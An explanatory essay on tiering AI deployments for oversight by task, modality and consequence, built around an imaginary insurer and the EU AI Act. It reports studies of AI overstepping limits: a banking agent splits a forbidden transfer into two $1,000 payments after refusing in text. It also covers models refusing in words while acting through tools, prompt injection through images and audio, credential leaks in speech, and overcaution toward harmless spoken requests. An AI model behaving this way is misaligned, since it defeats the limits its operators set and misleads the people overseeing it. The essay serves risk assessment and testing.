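# Classifying AI deployments by task, modality and consequence to set oversight

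## What is being classified, and why

Classifying AI deployments means sorting an organisation's uses of AI by how much harm an error or misuse could do, so that riskier uses get more checking. A deployment is a model together with its prompts, tools, permissions, data, safeguards, users and setting, put to a particular use. One model can be part of many deployments. The organisation assigns each deployment to a tier, a class with a set of oversight requirements. Oversight consists of testing before release, human review of outputs or actions, and monitoring during use.

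*Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025), a memo from an expert meeting at Oxford, describes tiers as categories that fix the response before a system is classified. A company that has already written down what it will do at each level has less room to weaken those commitments when a launch date is near.

### One model, four deployments

An imaginary insurer will serve as the example throughout. It licenses one language model and uses it in four ways.

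Deployment A uses a model to summarise the forms, letters and assessors' reports in a claim file on one page. A claims handler reads this page before opening the file, or sometimes instead of opening it.

In Deployment B, the model reads the same documents but recommends whether to refuse a claim and gives reasons. A handler makes the decision and signs the letter.

Deployment C answers customers by telephone in a synthetic voice, looking up policies while the customer waits. Nobody at the insurer hears an answer before the customer does.

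Deployment D pays claims. It is an agent, which is an AI system with tools for taking actions. It can approve a claim and send the money without asking anyone, up to a set limit, and it passes claims above that limit to a person.

These deployments differ in task, modality and consequence. Task covers what the insurer uses the system to do and the output's role in a decision or action. Modality is the kind of input or output: documents in A and B, live speech in C, and control of a payment system in D. Consequence is the harm that could result from an error or misuse. An assessor judges that harm by its severity, its reach (how many people it affects), its duration and whether it can be reversed.

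They also differ in the role people play. B has a human in the loop, because a person must approve the output before it takes effect. If a supervisor watched D's payments as they went out and could stop them, D would have a human on the loop, meaning someone who can step in but does not approve each action. The further a system acts without a person deciding or approving each step, the more autonomy it has.

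### Why the model is not enough

Suppose the model misreads the date on which a policy lapsed. In A the mistake is a wrong line in a summary, and a handler who knows the file may catch it. In B it becomes a reason to refuse a valid claim. In C a customer hears that she has no cover and may never file her claim. In D the agent leaves a valid claim unpaid, or pays an invalid one and the insurer may not get the money back.

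Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, a proposed method for deciding whether to authorise an AI system, calls a deployment decision "a decision about a system, not about a model". The method splits the expected loss from a given kind of failure into three factors:

expected loss = P(failure) × P(harm, given the failure) × expected severity, given the failure and the harm

Some invented numbers show how much the setting can matter. Suppose the model misreads one file in a hundred in both A and D. In A, handlers catch nine in ten misreadings and the rest cost $200 each, so the expected loss per file is 0.01 × 0.1 × $200, or $0.20. In D, nine in ten misreadings cost $800 each and the rest do no damage, so the expected loss per file is 0.01 × 0.9 × $800, or $7.20. The expected loss is 36 times larger in D, even though the model is equally accurate in both settings.

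Srivastava acknowledges the formula's limits. It works only for harms that come in units, such as money or hours of outage, so it doesn't count a sick claimant's months without treatment. It also excludes harm that occurs without a failure, when a system does what its owner intended or when somebody misuses it. The method as a whole is a specification that nobody has yet validated empirically.

The example also held the first factor constant, as though the failure rate depended only on the model. An earlier version of the formula, by Srivastava and Sah, assumed that the chance of failure stays the same however far a firm automates the work. Two experiments from 2026 suggest that this assumption is too optimistic.

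Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Specifications Matter*, gave a model the same harmful requests as a chatbot and as an agent with tools. It refused 58% of them as a chatbot and 3% as an agent. They then added the parts of the agent's set-up one at a time and found that most of the decline came from the tool descriptions, and more from their format than their content. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, an internal signal that separates harmful from harmless requests scored 0.927 in the chatbot and 0.740 in the full agent. Rewriting the same tool descriptions as plain text, without the usual machine-readable structure, raised the score to 0.885. The model was Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from 2024, so the size of the drop should not be assumed to hold for current systems. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model handles harmful requests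 in agent settings more safely than its predecessor. The method of testing a model in the configuration that will run still applies to current systems.

The other experiment is close to deployment D. Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, built a simulated bank that limited each transfer to $1,000 and banned splitting a payment to get around the limit. They gave the same requests to two older open models, with and without a tool for making transfers. Without the tool, Llama 3.1 70B never gave advice that broke the rules. With it, the model attempted or completed forbidden transfers in 63% of the baseline cases, and in 85% of cases where the request described the transfer as an internal adjustment. In one case, the model refused in text to move $2,000, but when given the tool it sent $1,000 twice.

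The comparison is less clear-cut than the abstract suggests. Yu and colleagues report perfect compliance in text there, but Mistral 7B, the other model, gave rule-breaking advice in response to 18% of requests in two categories. A chatbot can also break a payment rule only in words, so the two conditions do not measure quite the same thing. Even so, an insurer that had tested its model only by asking about the payment limit would have learned little about deployment D.

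### Inherent and residual risk

Safeguards are also part of the deployment, but deciding when to count them is awkward. Inherent risk is a deployment's risk before counting its safeguards, and residual risk is what remains after counting them.

Published schemes differ on whether human approval is an input to the risk grade or a result of it. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scoring scheme for agents that companies build in-house, uses it as an input. On one of its twelve dimensions, an agent scores low if a person must approve every action and high if nobody supervises it in real time. In *AI and Human Oversight* (2025), the assessor grades the risk first, and the grade determines the human's role. The human is on the loop for low to medium risk and in the loop for medium to medium-high risk. At the highest risk, the human makes the decision and uses the system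 only for support.

Either approach works alone, but mixing them carelessly can make the classification circular. For example, if the insurer adds an approval step to D, D's tier falls, and the lower tier no longer requires an approval step. Srivastava avoids this by classifying deployments by inherent consequence, which does not drop when a control is added. The control counts later, as evidence on whether the system may run. A well-protected deployment therefore starts in the same class as an unprotected one, which teams that have invested in safeguards may find unfair.

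### The case for unequal checking

The simplest argument for tiers is that staff have limited time for checking. Say the insurer's model produces 8,000 summaries, 400 refusal recommendations, 1,500 calls and 600 payments a day, and staff can properly check 525 of these 10,500 items. Under a uniform rule, they would check 5% of each type. They would spend most of their effort on 400 summaries and check only 20 of the 400 refusals. The same staff could instead check every refusal and still have time for 125 other items. To decide whether they should, whoever classifies the tasks has to judge how bad a wrong refusal is compared with a wrong payment or a bad answer on the telephone.

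The computing power available for automated checks is also limited. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company's internal monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models, though this varies widely between workloads. A firm might accept that overhead for an agent that moves money but not for a tool that tidies up meeting notes.

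So the schemes set stricter requirements for higher-tier deployments. In *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a framework covering an agent's whole life cycle, a low-tier deployment may need only a light self-assessment, while a critical one, such as clinical AI or infrastructure control, needs a formal safety analysis and independent red-teaming (attempts by outsiders to make the system fail).

Uniform rules have the advantage that nobody has to judge which deployments are dangerous, so nobody can get that judgment wrong or skew it to suit themselves. A tiering scheme requires that judgment, and it is only as good as the facts and incentives of the person who fills in the form, who is often on the team that wants to launch. Srivastava gives the examples of reviewers who approve everything and of monitoring for which no one is responsible, both of which look like safeguards on a form. The same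 difficulty arises when somebody must decide how much risk each tier may contain. Caputo and colleagues call this an important political question and note that, without regulation, the leading AI companies are answering it for themselves.

### Where the idea comes from

Since before modern AI, safety standards in defence, aviation and medical devices have sorted software into levels by the harm a failure could cause, with stricter development and testing at the higher levels. These standards reflect a habit of assessing a system in the setting where it operates. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) describes how traditional safety engineers assess a self-driving vehicle together with its road layout, speed limits and weather.

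Germany's Data Ethics Commission, an expert body that the federal government set up in 2018, applied the idea to algorithms in general. It held that systems with greater potential for harm should face stricter requirements. The Data Ethics Commission (2019) judged that potential by the likelihood and severity of harm, considered the whole system including the people in it, and drew the result as a five-level pyramid.

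| Level | Potential for harm | Proposed response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Zero or negligible | No special measures |
| 2 | Some | Measures such as a published risk assessment, transparency duties and checks after release |
| 3 | Regular or significant | In addition, measures such as approval before use |
| 4 | Serious | In addition, measures such as a live connection through which regulators can watch the system |
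| 5 | Untenable | Complete or partial ban |

The Commission asked the legislator to write one set of criteria for everyone so that operators would not invent their own. It recommended a new EU regulation containing the general rules.

In 2021 the European Commission proposed an AI regulation with categories for unacceptable, high and limited risk. The Council and the European Parliament then added a chapter on general-purpose models, which can serve many uses. *AI Act* (2025), a regularly updated European Parliament briefing, explains that the resulting law regulates AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities. The EU published the law in 2024 and amended it in 2026, and the last of its rules for high-risk systems will apply from August 2028.

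### Deployment tiers and capability thresholds

AI companies also classify models by capability, in policies known as frontier safety frameworks. These set thresholds for what a model could do and name the protections a company needs once a model crosses one. Capability thresholds are easy to confuse with deployment tiers, since both produce labels such as "high" and "critical".

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches the High threshold if it significantly increases existing routes to severe harm, and Critical if it opens a route with no ready precedent. Severe harm here means death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Even ten thousand wrongly refused insurance claims would fall far short of that.

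In September 2026 OpenAI broadly released GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach Critical for cybersecurity, with stronger protections against harmful hacking. If the insurer built on Astra, deployments A to D would all share that rating, which would not help anyone decide whether a handler should sign off refusals. A small, old model well below every threshold could still repeatedly refuse valid claims.

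There are good reasons to classify models as well. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in their newsletter that AI safety is not a model property. *AI safety is sometimes a model property* replied that some protections make sense at the level of the model and others at the level of the system or its setting. The insurer, for example, cannot retrain the model to resist misuse, and the model's developer does not know what limit the insurer has put on payments.

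The boundary between the two kinds of label is not sharp. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, covers catastrophic risks and leaves other concerns to documents such as the company's usage policy. But the first column of its table is headed "Capability or usage threshold", and one row applies to AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets, which are both facts about a deployment. OpenAI plans to revise its framework to better reflect the environments in which its models operate.

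An insurer also needs to know a model's capabilities to classify a deployment. An agent that can find and exploit unknown software flaws poses a different risk when connected to a payment system than one that cannot, even if both have the same instructions and the same limit.

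## Task: what the system does and what its output decides

A form with a single box for "task" will collect answers that can't be compared, because people can reasonably interpret the word in different ways. For deployment A, someone at the insurer could write "summarising", which is the activity, "health claims", which is the field of use, or "helps the handler decide", which describes how much weight the output has in the final decision.

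A system's activity, its field and the weight of its output vary independently. A model can summarise novels for a book club or medical reports for a claims department. In health care, it can recommend a clinic with convenient parking or recommend against surgery. A system that recommends which claims to refuse carries far more weight if handlers follow it almost every time than if they treat it as one opinion among several.

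### Naming the activity

*AI Use Taxonomy* (Theofanos, Choong and Jensen, 2024), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), divides AI use into 16 activities, including content synthesis, detection, prediction, recommendation, decision making and process automation. The activities do not depend on the technique behind a system or the field of use, and a task combines one or more of them. The researchers started from common uses in industry and checked their list against catalogues of AI projects at NIST and across the US government.

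The list of activities is meant to help people measure AI systems. The right performance measures for monitoring probably differ from those for recommendation, and a team that can test summaries of doctors' notes may be able to reuse its methods on claim files. The list includes no method for combining the measures into one when a system performs several activities.

The list does not rank activities by danger. Recommendation, for example, covers both a shopping suggestion and a proposal to refuse a claim. The category also fits deployment B imperfectly, because Theofanos and colleagues define recommendation as offering a manageable set of options. B offers one option with reasons, which is closer to making the decision.

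The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, lists seven task categories in its framework for classifying AI systems (2022): recognition, event detection, forecasting, personalisation, interaction support, goal-driven optimisation and reasoning with knowledge structures. It calls systems that combine several of these tasks "composite". The insurer's deployments fit the two lists roughly as follows.

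| Deployment | Activity in Theofanos and colleagues | Task in the OECD framework | Who acts on the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: summaries | Content synthesis | Content generation (composite) | Claims handler |
| B: refusal advice | Recommendation | Reasoning with knowledge structures | Claims handler |
| C: telephone answers | Digital assistance, information retrieval | Interaction support | Customer |
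| D: payments | Decision making, process automation | Control system (composite) | The agent, up to its limit |

The OECD framework has a separate scale for autonomy. It runs from systems whose output people can use or ignore, through human in the loop and human on the loop, to systems that act without human involvement. A and B are both near the bottom because neither can act by itself. The scale is therefore little help in judging how much B's advice sways the handler.

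People also find a system's autonomy harder to judge than its task. The OECD invited volunteers to classify seven real systems, such as a shopping recommendation engine and a voice assistant, and 151 completed the survey. Average consistency, roughly the share of people who gave the same answer, was 78% for the system's task. It was only 56% for the level of autonomy and 58% for the degree of human involvement, although each of those questions had just three possible answers. The percentages are not strictly comparable, because the OECD averaged across answers where a criterion had several parts. Respondents were also mostly judging other people's systems, and an insurer should know its own deployments better. Even so, letting each team interpret "autonomy" for itself would be unwise.

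Combining several taxonomies may work better than searching for a perfect one. Participants in a NIST workshop on classifying the tools that AI models use proposed several approaches, including sorting by function, by risk and by access. Some suggested crossing several taxonomies as a promising direction for future work.

### Article 6 as a decision procedure

Under Article 6 of the EU's AI Act, activity, field and weight together determine whether a system is high-risk. The Act places duties on a high-risk system's provider, the organisation that develops it or puts it on the market, and on its deployer, the organisation that uses it. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, illustrate the test with examples of systems that are high-risk and systems that are not. The guidelines are not binding, and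 only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

The provider carries out the test before release. The test starts from the system's intended purpose, which is the use the provider states in its instructions, sales materials and technical documents.

The provider first checks the product-safety route. This route covers products that an outside body must assess under the EU safety laws in Annex I of the Act. An AI system is high-risk if it is itself such a product or serves as a safety component in one. No exemption is available for such a system. Some medical devices are high-risk under this route.

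Otherwise, the provider turns to Annex III, which covers eight areas:

- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
- education and vocational training
- employment and the management of workers
- essential private and public services
- law enforcement
- migration, asylum and border control
- justice and democratic processes

Annex III lists particular uses within each of these areas, so working in an area does not by itself make a system high-risk. A use that is missing from the list is outside the high-risk class until the Commission adds it. In essential services, for example, the list includes assessing a person's creditworthiness. The European Commission interprets it as excluding the assessment of a company's creditworthiness from business data and the pricing of car or home insurance.

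A system with a listed use can still qualify for one of four exemptions in Article 6(3), which all cover systems that do not materially influence the outcome of a decision. The examples below come from the Commission's draft.

| Exemption | A use that could qualify | What would rule it out |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow procedural task | Filing visa documents in fixed folders | Marking documents as useful or less useful |
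| Improving completed human work | Polishing a manager's finished promotion report | Proposing a substantially different result |
| Detecting decision patterns | Comparing finished benefit decisions with earlier ones | Proposing outcomes in live cases |
| Preparatory task | Giving a benefits officer references to the relevant law | Evaluating the case or recommending a result |

A system needs to meet only one of the four exemptions, but the European Commission interprets them all narrowly. The exemption for detecting decision patterns allows the most influence, because someone may change a decision after the system finds a discrepancy. A person must first properly review the case, including the evidence behind the original decision.

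A system that profiles people cannot use any of the four exemptions. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their health, reliability, finances or performance at work. Sorting people by age or height is not necessarily profiling, because it may not involve predicting or judging anything about them. The Commission gives the example of a tool that looks for inconsistencies in a company's hiring decisions. The tool might have qualified for the exemption for detecting decision patterns, but it stays high-risk because it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics.

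A provider that relies on an exemption must write down its reasons and register the system in an EU database. National authorities can overrule the provider, and can fine it if it misclassified the system to avoid the rules. Nobody applying the Annex III test estimates how much harm the particular system could do. Lawmakers made that judgment in advance, when they chose the listed uses and the exemptions.

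### Running A and B through the test

Suppose the insurer sells private health insurance in the EU. A and B are not safety components of any product, so the provider checks Annex III. The closest entry covers risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance. The European Commission says this entry excludes claims management, including systems that check whether a claim is valid or calculate how much to pay, though it accepts that the outcome might affect a customer's enjoyment of the insurance. The law firm William Fry reads the entry the same way in *High-Risk AI in Financial Services*.

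Neither A nor B is therefore high-risk, so the law puts a tool that recommends refusing a cancer claim in the same class as one that summarises the file. The Commission's general defence of a short list is that it avoids burdening most systems, and consumer and data protection law still apply to those left out. But an insurer that copied the legal classes into its own scheme would give A and B the same tier, even though a mistake in B can harm a customer far more.

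B becomes high-risk if a public authority delegates decisions on public healthcare benefits to the insurer, because Annex III covers systems that evaluate a person's eligibility for such benefits on an authority's behalf. The European Commission gives a similar example of a system that recommends to a case handler whether to grant unemployment benefit.

Deployment A also has a listed use, but it can qualify for an exemption. The draft describes a nearly identical system, which summarises medical reports for a handler who decides on healthcare benefits. The Commission treats that system's task as both procedural and preparatory, because the system only summarises and the handler must review the relevant information in the reports before deciding.

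The insurer's handlers sometimes read the summary instead of opening the file. If its procedures allow this, A does not meet that condition and so does not fit the example. The draft also says that a system that labels documents as useful or less useful goes beyond a narrow procedural task, yet a one-page summary of a thick file makes the same kind of choice whenever it leaves something out. If the insurer added a rating of the claimant's reliability to each summary, A would be profiling people and would lose the exemption.

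Two chatbots with the same model and screen can be classified differently because they do different tasks. In the European Commission's examples, two chatbots answer questions from a handler who is deciding on somebody's benefits. The one that supplies facts from the file, such as the applicant's age, is exempt from the high-risk category, while the one that answers legal questions about the applicant's case is high-risk because its answers materially influence the decision.

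### Human approval and combined systems

B stays high-risk in the public-benefits case even though a handler makes every decision and signs every letter. The European Commission reasons that human involvement cannot change a system's purpose, so it "has no effect on the classification". Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026), a legal blog's guide to the draft, states that there is no human-in-the-loop exemption. Human oversight is one of the duties that apply once a system is high-risk, so adding an approval step cannot lower the system's class.

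The same reasoning applies to systems that only select cases for people to examine. A tool that flags suspicious applications for sickness benefit is high-risk, even though a person investigates each flagged case, because the flag itself can delay or suspend a payment.

Human involvement is still evidence about the task. A provider can cite it to show that the system only prepares for a decision or improves finished work, as with the medical summaries. But a system that recommends decisions does not qualify as low-risk just because someone must approve them. The legal test does not cover whether that approval catches mistakes, which is an empirical question.

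Another way to avoid the high-risk class would be to split a system into harmless-looking parts. The European Commission prevents this by treating several AI systems as one if their joint outputs materially influence a decision about an individual. Suppose the insurer connected A to B, so that B based its recommendations on A's summaries without reading the original documents. The pair would count as one high-risk system. A would lose the exemption it has when a handler reads its summaries alongside the file, even if the summaries themselves stayed the same.

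The rule extends to agents whose linked actions serve a high-risk purpose. A part of such a system can remain exempt if it is separable and its outputs do not shape the decision. For instance, translating an application into the handler's language is exempt by itself, but an insurer would have to reassess that exemption if the translation went straight into an automated eligibility check.

### The dates, and the missing final guidelines

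The rules for high-risk systems do not yet apply. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the amending law known as the AI Omnibus, postponed them. According to the European Commission's draft, the start date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for the product-safety route.

The Commission was supposed to publish its guidelines on high-risk AI by 2 February 2026, six months before the first set of rules was due to start. According to *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, the delay played a key role in speeding the postponement through. More than 110 EU-based businesses were among those who had lobbied for a two-year pause.

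The May text is also still a draft. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, a guide from a compliance software company, reports that the Commission extended its consultation to 23 July and promised to adopt final guidelines by the end of the year. The Commission appears not to have published an adopted version by early December. The examples above could still change, including the exclusion of claims management, so a provider that relies on any of them should record which version of the text it used.

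### Assistants with no single task

The main objection to classifying by task is that many people now use AI through general-purpose assistants, which have no single task. The same assistant may write a birthday poem and later give advice about chest pain.

In 2022, the OECD concluded that its classification framework suited specific applications better than generic systems. Its survey respondents agreed more about specific applications, such as credit scoring, than about general ones, such as voice assistants. The OECD also tried the framework on GPT-3, an early general-purpose language model, and warned that most of what the system did would depend on the final application.

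Microsoft's study *How people use Copilot for Health* (Costa-Gomes, Tolmachev and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 500,000 health conversations with its Copilot assistant from January 2026. The researchers removed identifying details, left out business and school accounts, and used a language model to sort the conversations into 12 categories. Nearly one in five involved a particular person's symptoms or condition: 10.9% were about symptoms, test results and similar worries, and 8.0% were about managing a condition. One in seven of these concerned someone other than the user, such as a child or an ageing parent.

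The true share is probably higher. General health information made up another 40.7%, and Costa-Gomes and colleagues explain that their classifier defaulted to this label in uncertain cases. Somebody who asks about the side effects of metformin, a diabetes drug, may be curious or may have just taken it. The figures are shares of Copilot's health conversations in one month, not of all its conversations, and the researchers could not see what people did with the answers. Even so, a company that classified Copilot as a general writing and search tool would overlook a large amount of medical advice. Microsoft says it does not intend Copilot to replace professional medical advice, but people still ask it for such advice.

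#### Classify by foreseeable use

One reply is to hold the provider responsible for the uses it can foresee, as the European Commission does when a provider presents a system as suitable for almost anything. Unless the provider consistently excludes high-risk uses, the Commission counts them as part of the intended purpose, particularly when they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's advertising promotes them.

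The law firm DLA Piper (2026) describes this as in effect a presumption that broadly marketed systems have high-risk purposes, and thinks it may set a high bar for providers. Many providers advertise their assistants for recruitment or legal research.

This reply stops companies from profiting from a use while disowning it, but it is a crude way to set oversight. If an assistant is high-risk because someone could use it to screen job applicants, then a birthday poem it writes also comes from a high-risk system, and the label does not help in deciding which outputs to check. The reply also works only for uses listed in Annex III. Asking Copilot about a headache does not clearly match any of them, since the nearest entry covers emergency calls and emergency patient triage. An assistant that counted as a medical device might still qualify as high-risk through the product-safety route.

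#### Classify by product

A company can instead classify each product it builds on a model, as the insurer does with A to D. Each product has a narrower purpose, an owner and a known group of users, so an assessor can say what its output decides. Data Protection Report notes that a firm may take on the provider's legal duties if it gives a general model a high-risk job, for example by building an agent that sifts CVs. Anthropic's list of high-risk recommendations also focuses on particular uses of its models.

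Classifying by product works for most business software, but it fails for open-ended chat tools. The insurer may give its staff a general office assistant and classify it as a drafting tool. If a handler pastes in a claim file and asks whether to refuse the claim, the assistant is doing the same task as deployment B, but without B's tests or reviewers.

#### Classify by request

The remaining option is to sort each request as it arrives and apply stricter checks to some of them. In the Copilot study, a language model sorted health conversations on a large scale, and Costa-Gomes and colleagues report that its labels agreed with those of clinical scientists on a sample. They suggest concentrating safety measures on the personal categories. The device and time of day could also help, since personal health questions were more common on phones, and questions about symptoms increased in the evening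 and at night, when it is harder to reach a doctor.

Sorting live requests is harder than sorting old conversations. The researchers' system worked from summaries of whole conversations, but a live classifier has to sort each request before the rest of the conversation has happened. A user may ask three general questions about a drug and only then mention having taken a double dose.

The researchers label unclear questions as general information, which is reasonable in a study designed to avoid exaggeration. In a live assistant, this rule would also be risky because it would send some patients' questions to the lighter checks. A cautious company could reverse the rule and treat every request for general health information as personal. On the January figures, that would raise the share of health conversations under stricter checks from about 19% to about 60%, and many of the added conversations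 would come from people who were only curious.

For an open assistant, a workable compromise is for the company to set a minimum level of checking based on the product and raise it depending on the request. The company would still have to decide how many curious people to inconvenience for each patient it identifies, which depends on how much harm a bad answer could do.

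## Modality: how the kind of input and output changes the checks needed

Two deployments that do the same task can need different checks because their kinds of input and output differ. Suppose the insurer adds a typed version of deployment C to its website. Both versions look up the same policies and answer the same questions. But the telephone version also receives the caller's voice and replies in a synthetic one, and a supervisor has to listen to a call to review it.

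Switching from typing to speech changes what the system can infer about a customer, how convincing its answers sound, how outsiders can slip instructions into it, and how long a person needs to check its work. Images and video raise the same four issues to different degrees.

### What a voice or face reveals

A spoken question gives clues that a typed one mostly lacks about the speaker's identity, age, sex, accent and mood, and the background sound may reveal who else is listening. A photograph of a face gives similar clues. The user may not have meant to supply any of this information.

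A speech model can go wrong by using clues in a speaker's voice that it should ignore. *VoxSafeBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave speech models identical scripts in two different voices and asked, for example, which speaker would make the better chief architect. The fair answer is that there is no basis for choosing between them. On English questions about competence, Google's Gemini-3-Pro gave a fair answer 69% of the time when a written text stated the demographic difference, but only 4% when the voices alone conveyed it. The written and spoken questions did not match word for word, so the modality may not explain the whole drop.

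A system can also ignore a clue it should use. In another test, a child's voice asked for help with tasks such as using a power drill, and the system should have recognized that the speaker was a child and suggested finding an adult. OpenAI's GPT-4o-Audio simply answered every time. The best model, Gemini-3-Flash, took the child into account in 49% of cases. When the researchers instead wrote "The speaker is a child" into the transcript, the safest text model did so in 92.5% of cases. The leading speech models could usually identify such clues when asked directly, so they often failed to act on clues they could detect.

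### How convincing an output is

Synthetic speech can now closely match a real person's voice. CosyVoice3, the speech generator Wang and colleagues used for most of their test recordings, has reported scores of 71.8% in English and 78.0% in Chinese on a standard measure of similarity to a given speaker. Real recordings score 73.4% and 75.5%. The measure compares recordings, so it doesn't show how often a clone would fool a listener who knows the person.

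One of the insurer's customers may take C for a member of staff and give its answer more weight than she would give a chatbot's. A fraudster may also call C with a copy of a customer's voice, so C should not accept a familiar voice as proof of identity. The typed version has neither problem, although it is open to other kinds of impersonation.

### How untrusted content gets in

Claimants write much of the input to deployment A. A language model receives its instructions and source material together, so it may follow a sentence in a document as though the insurer had written it. Security researchers call this prompt injection. It can happen with plain text, but other modalities create more opportunities for it. A filter that scans typed text will miss words inside a photograph, and a web page can contain text that visitors never see.

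Wang and colleagues found that models refused unsafe instructions much less often when they came from a tool's output than when they came from the user. They also tested recordings in which a second, unsafe request was audible behind a harmless one. Depending on the model, 47% to 82% of the unsafe responses were to requests that the same model had handled safely when it heard them alone. Some models rarely gave unsafe responses. Kimi-Audio did so on only 5.1% of the English recordings, but it had handled every one of those requests safely when it heard them alone, so testing each request in isolation would have missed all of its failures.

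The insurer therefore needs to plant test instructions in every format an outsider can submit, including typed text, scanned letters and photographs.

### How long a person needs to check the output

A plan that counts every output as one check hides differences in how long outputs take to review. If C's 1,500 daily calls last six minutes on average, they produce 150 hours of audio a day, which would take about 19 people working eight-hour days to hear. Checking 525 of those calls a day would take staff 52.5 hours, while checking 525 one-page summaries at two minutes each would take 17.5 hours.

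Transcripts help reviewers only modestly. A six-minute call at 150 words a minute takes almost four minutes to read at 240 words a minute, though a reviewer can search or skim the transcript. The transcript may also not show an error, for example if the caller heard "fifty" and the software transcribed it as "fifteen".

The source's modality matters as much as the output's. A paragraph summarising an hour-long interview takes a minute to read, but checking that it leaves out nothing important takes about an hour. The same problem affects A when the claim file is long. C answers live, so it cannot have a human in the loop for each answer, however many reviewers the insurer hires.

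### Do results in text carry over?

Typed tests are easy to write and run, so a company may test a model only in text and assume it behaves the same way in other modalities. Several studies have checked this assumption by giving models matched requests in more than one modality.

*VoxSafeBench* is the largest of them, with 26,372 test items in English and Chinese and eight model variants. Part of it presents the same content as text and as speech. When requests made no attempt to get around the safeguards, GPT-4o-Audio and all the open models refused more than 91% of the harmful ones, and switching from text to speech made little difference. Gemini-3-Pro refused more of the English requests in clear speech (92.1%) than in text (82.5%).

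The Gemini models protected credentials, such as account numbers and software passwords, less well in speech than in text. On 800 items, Gemini-3-Pro restated the credential 24% of the time in text and about 80% of the time in speech. The test counts any restatement as a leak, which is stricter than some businesses would want, since a telephone service may have good reason to read a policy number back to a caller. Even so, an insurer that relied on the text result would greatly underestimate how often the model repeats credentials on the telephone.

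*Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (Ford, Van Doren and Dix, 2026) reports a test of eight commercial models on 726 harmful prompts. Half the prompts included an image, and each of these had a text-only equivalent. People rated the responses for harm without knowing which model had written them, giving 82,256 ratings. *Safe in Its Own Words* (2026) reports a smaller test of three open models on 100 items, which presented harmful instructions either as text or inside an image. The models also received written safety guidance. The table shows how often models failed in each study.

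| Test | Model | Failures in text | Failures in the other modality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credentials, text and speech (Wang and colleagues) | Gemini-3-Pro | 24% | 78–81% |
| | Gemini-3-Flash | 69% | 90% |
| | Qwen3-Omni | 73% | 69% |
| Harmful prompts, text and images (Ford and colleagues) | GPT-5 | 26% | 27% |
| | Qwen Omni | 34% | 35% |
| | Pixtral Large | 60% | 50% |
| Harmful instructions, text and images (*Safe in Its Own Words*) | LLaVA-CoT | 0% | 52% |
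| | R1-OneVision | 25% | 39% |
| | MiMo-VL-7B-RL | 2% | 21% |

Text was not consistently the safest modality in these results. GPT-5 did about equally badly with and without images, as did Claude Sonnet 4.5, at 19–20%. Pixtral Large did worse in text. The largest gap, LLaVA-CoT's, comes from a small test of an open research model, and the written guidance may have protected it only against written requests.

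The effect of switching from text to speech also varies by model. According to *Investigating Safety Vulnerabilities of Large Audio-Language Models Under Speaker Emotional Variations* (2025), Qwen2-Audio failed to refuse 1% of harmful requests in text and 7% in a neutral voice, while Typhoon-audio failed to refuse 56% in text and 84% in a neutral voice. The rates also changed with the speaker's emotion. *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security* (2026) reports small differences in opposite directions, with Phi4 giving more toxic responses to speech and Qwen2 to text.

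Models can also err by refusing too much. *AOR-Bench* (2026) tests audio models on harmless spoken requests that sound dangerous. The models refused some of these requests, and a system prompt that stressed safety made most models refuse more often. A caller who asks C whether her policy covers treatment after an overdose needs an answer, so the insurer should include such questions in its spoken tests.

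A model can also refuse a request in words and still act on it, as one did in Yu and colleagues' simulated bank. *Mind the GAP* (2026) reports 219 cases across six models in which the model refused a harmful request in its text but carried it out through a tool call, even though the prompts reinforced the safety rules. This evidence is weaker for video, which neither Wang and colleagues nor Ford and colleagues tested.

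Most of these models are older than the leading ones of December 2026, so their failure rates are a poor guide to what a company would find today. But the gaps differ so much in size and direction that nobody could have predicted them from the text results. A firm choosing a new model likewise won't know its gaps until it tests the model.

### Rules that depend on modality

Some regulators classify systems partly by the kind of data they handle. In three examples, a change of modality moves a system into a different legal class while its task stays much the same.

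#### Emotion in a voice and in a text

Under the EU's AI Act, a system counts as emotion recognition only if it infers people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data, such as a face or voice. All such systems are high-risk, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), except those the Act bans in workplaces and education. The organisation using the system must also tell the people exposed to it that it is in use.

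The ban has exceptions for medical and safety reasons. *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices part II*, a summary by the law firm CMS, gives the Commission's example of a banned use, in which a call centre tracks its employees' anger by webcam or voice recognition. The ban does not cover systems that infer emotions from written text.

The insurer might want to detect angry customers and transfer them to a person. Under the Act, a tool that detects anger from callers' voices is emotion recognition and would be high-risk, while one that uses only the wording of typed messages is not emotion recognition. If the voice tool also analysed the employee's voice after the transfer, it would closely resemble the banned call-centre system. A tool that transcribes calls and uses only the words is harder to classify, because those words began as speech.

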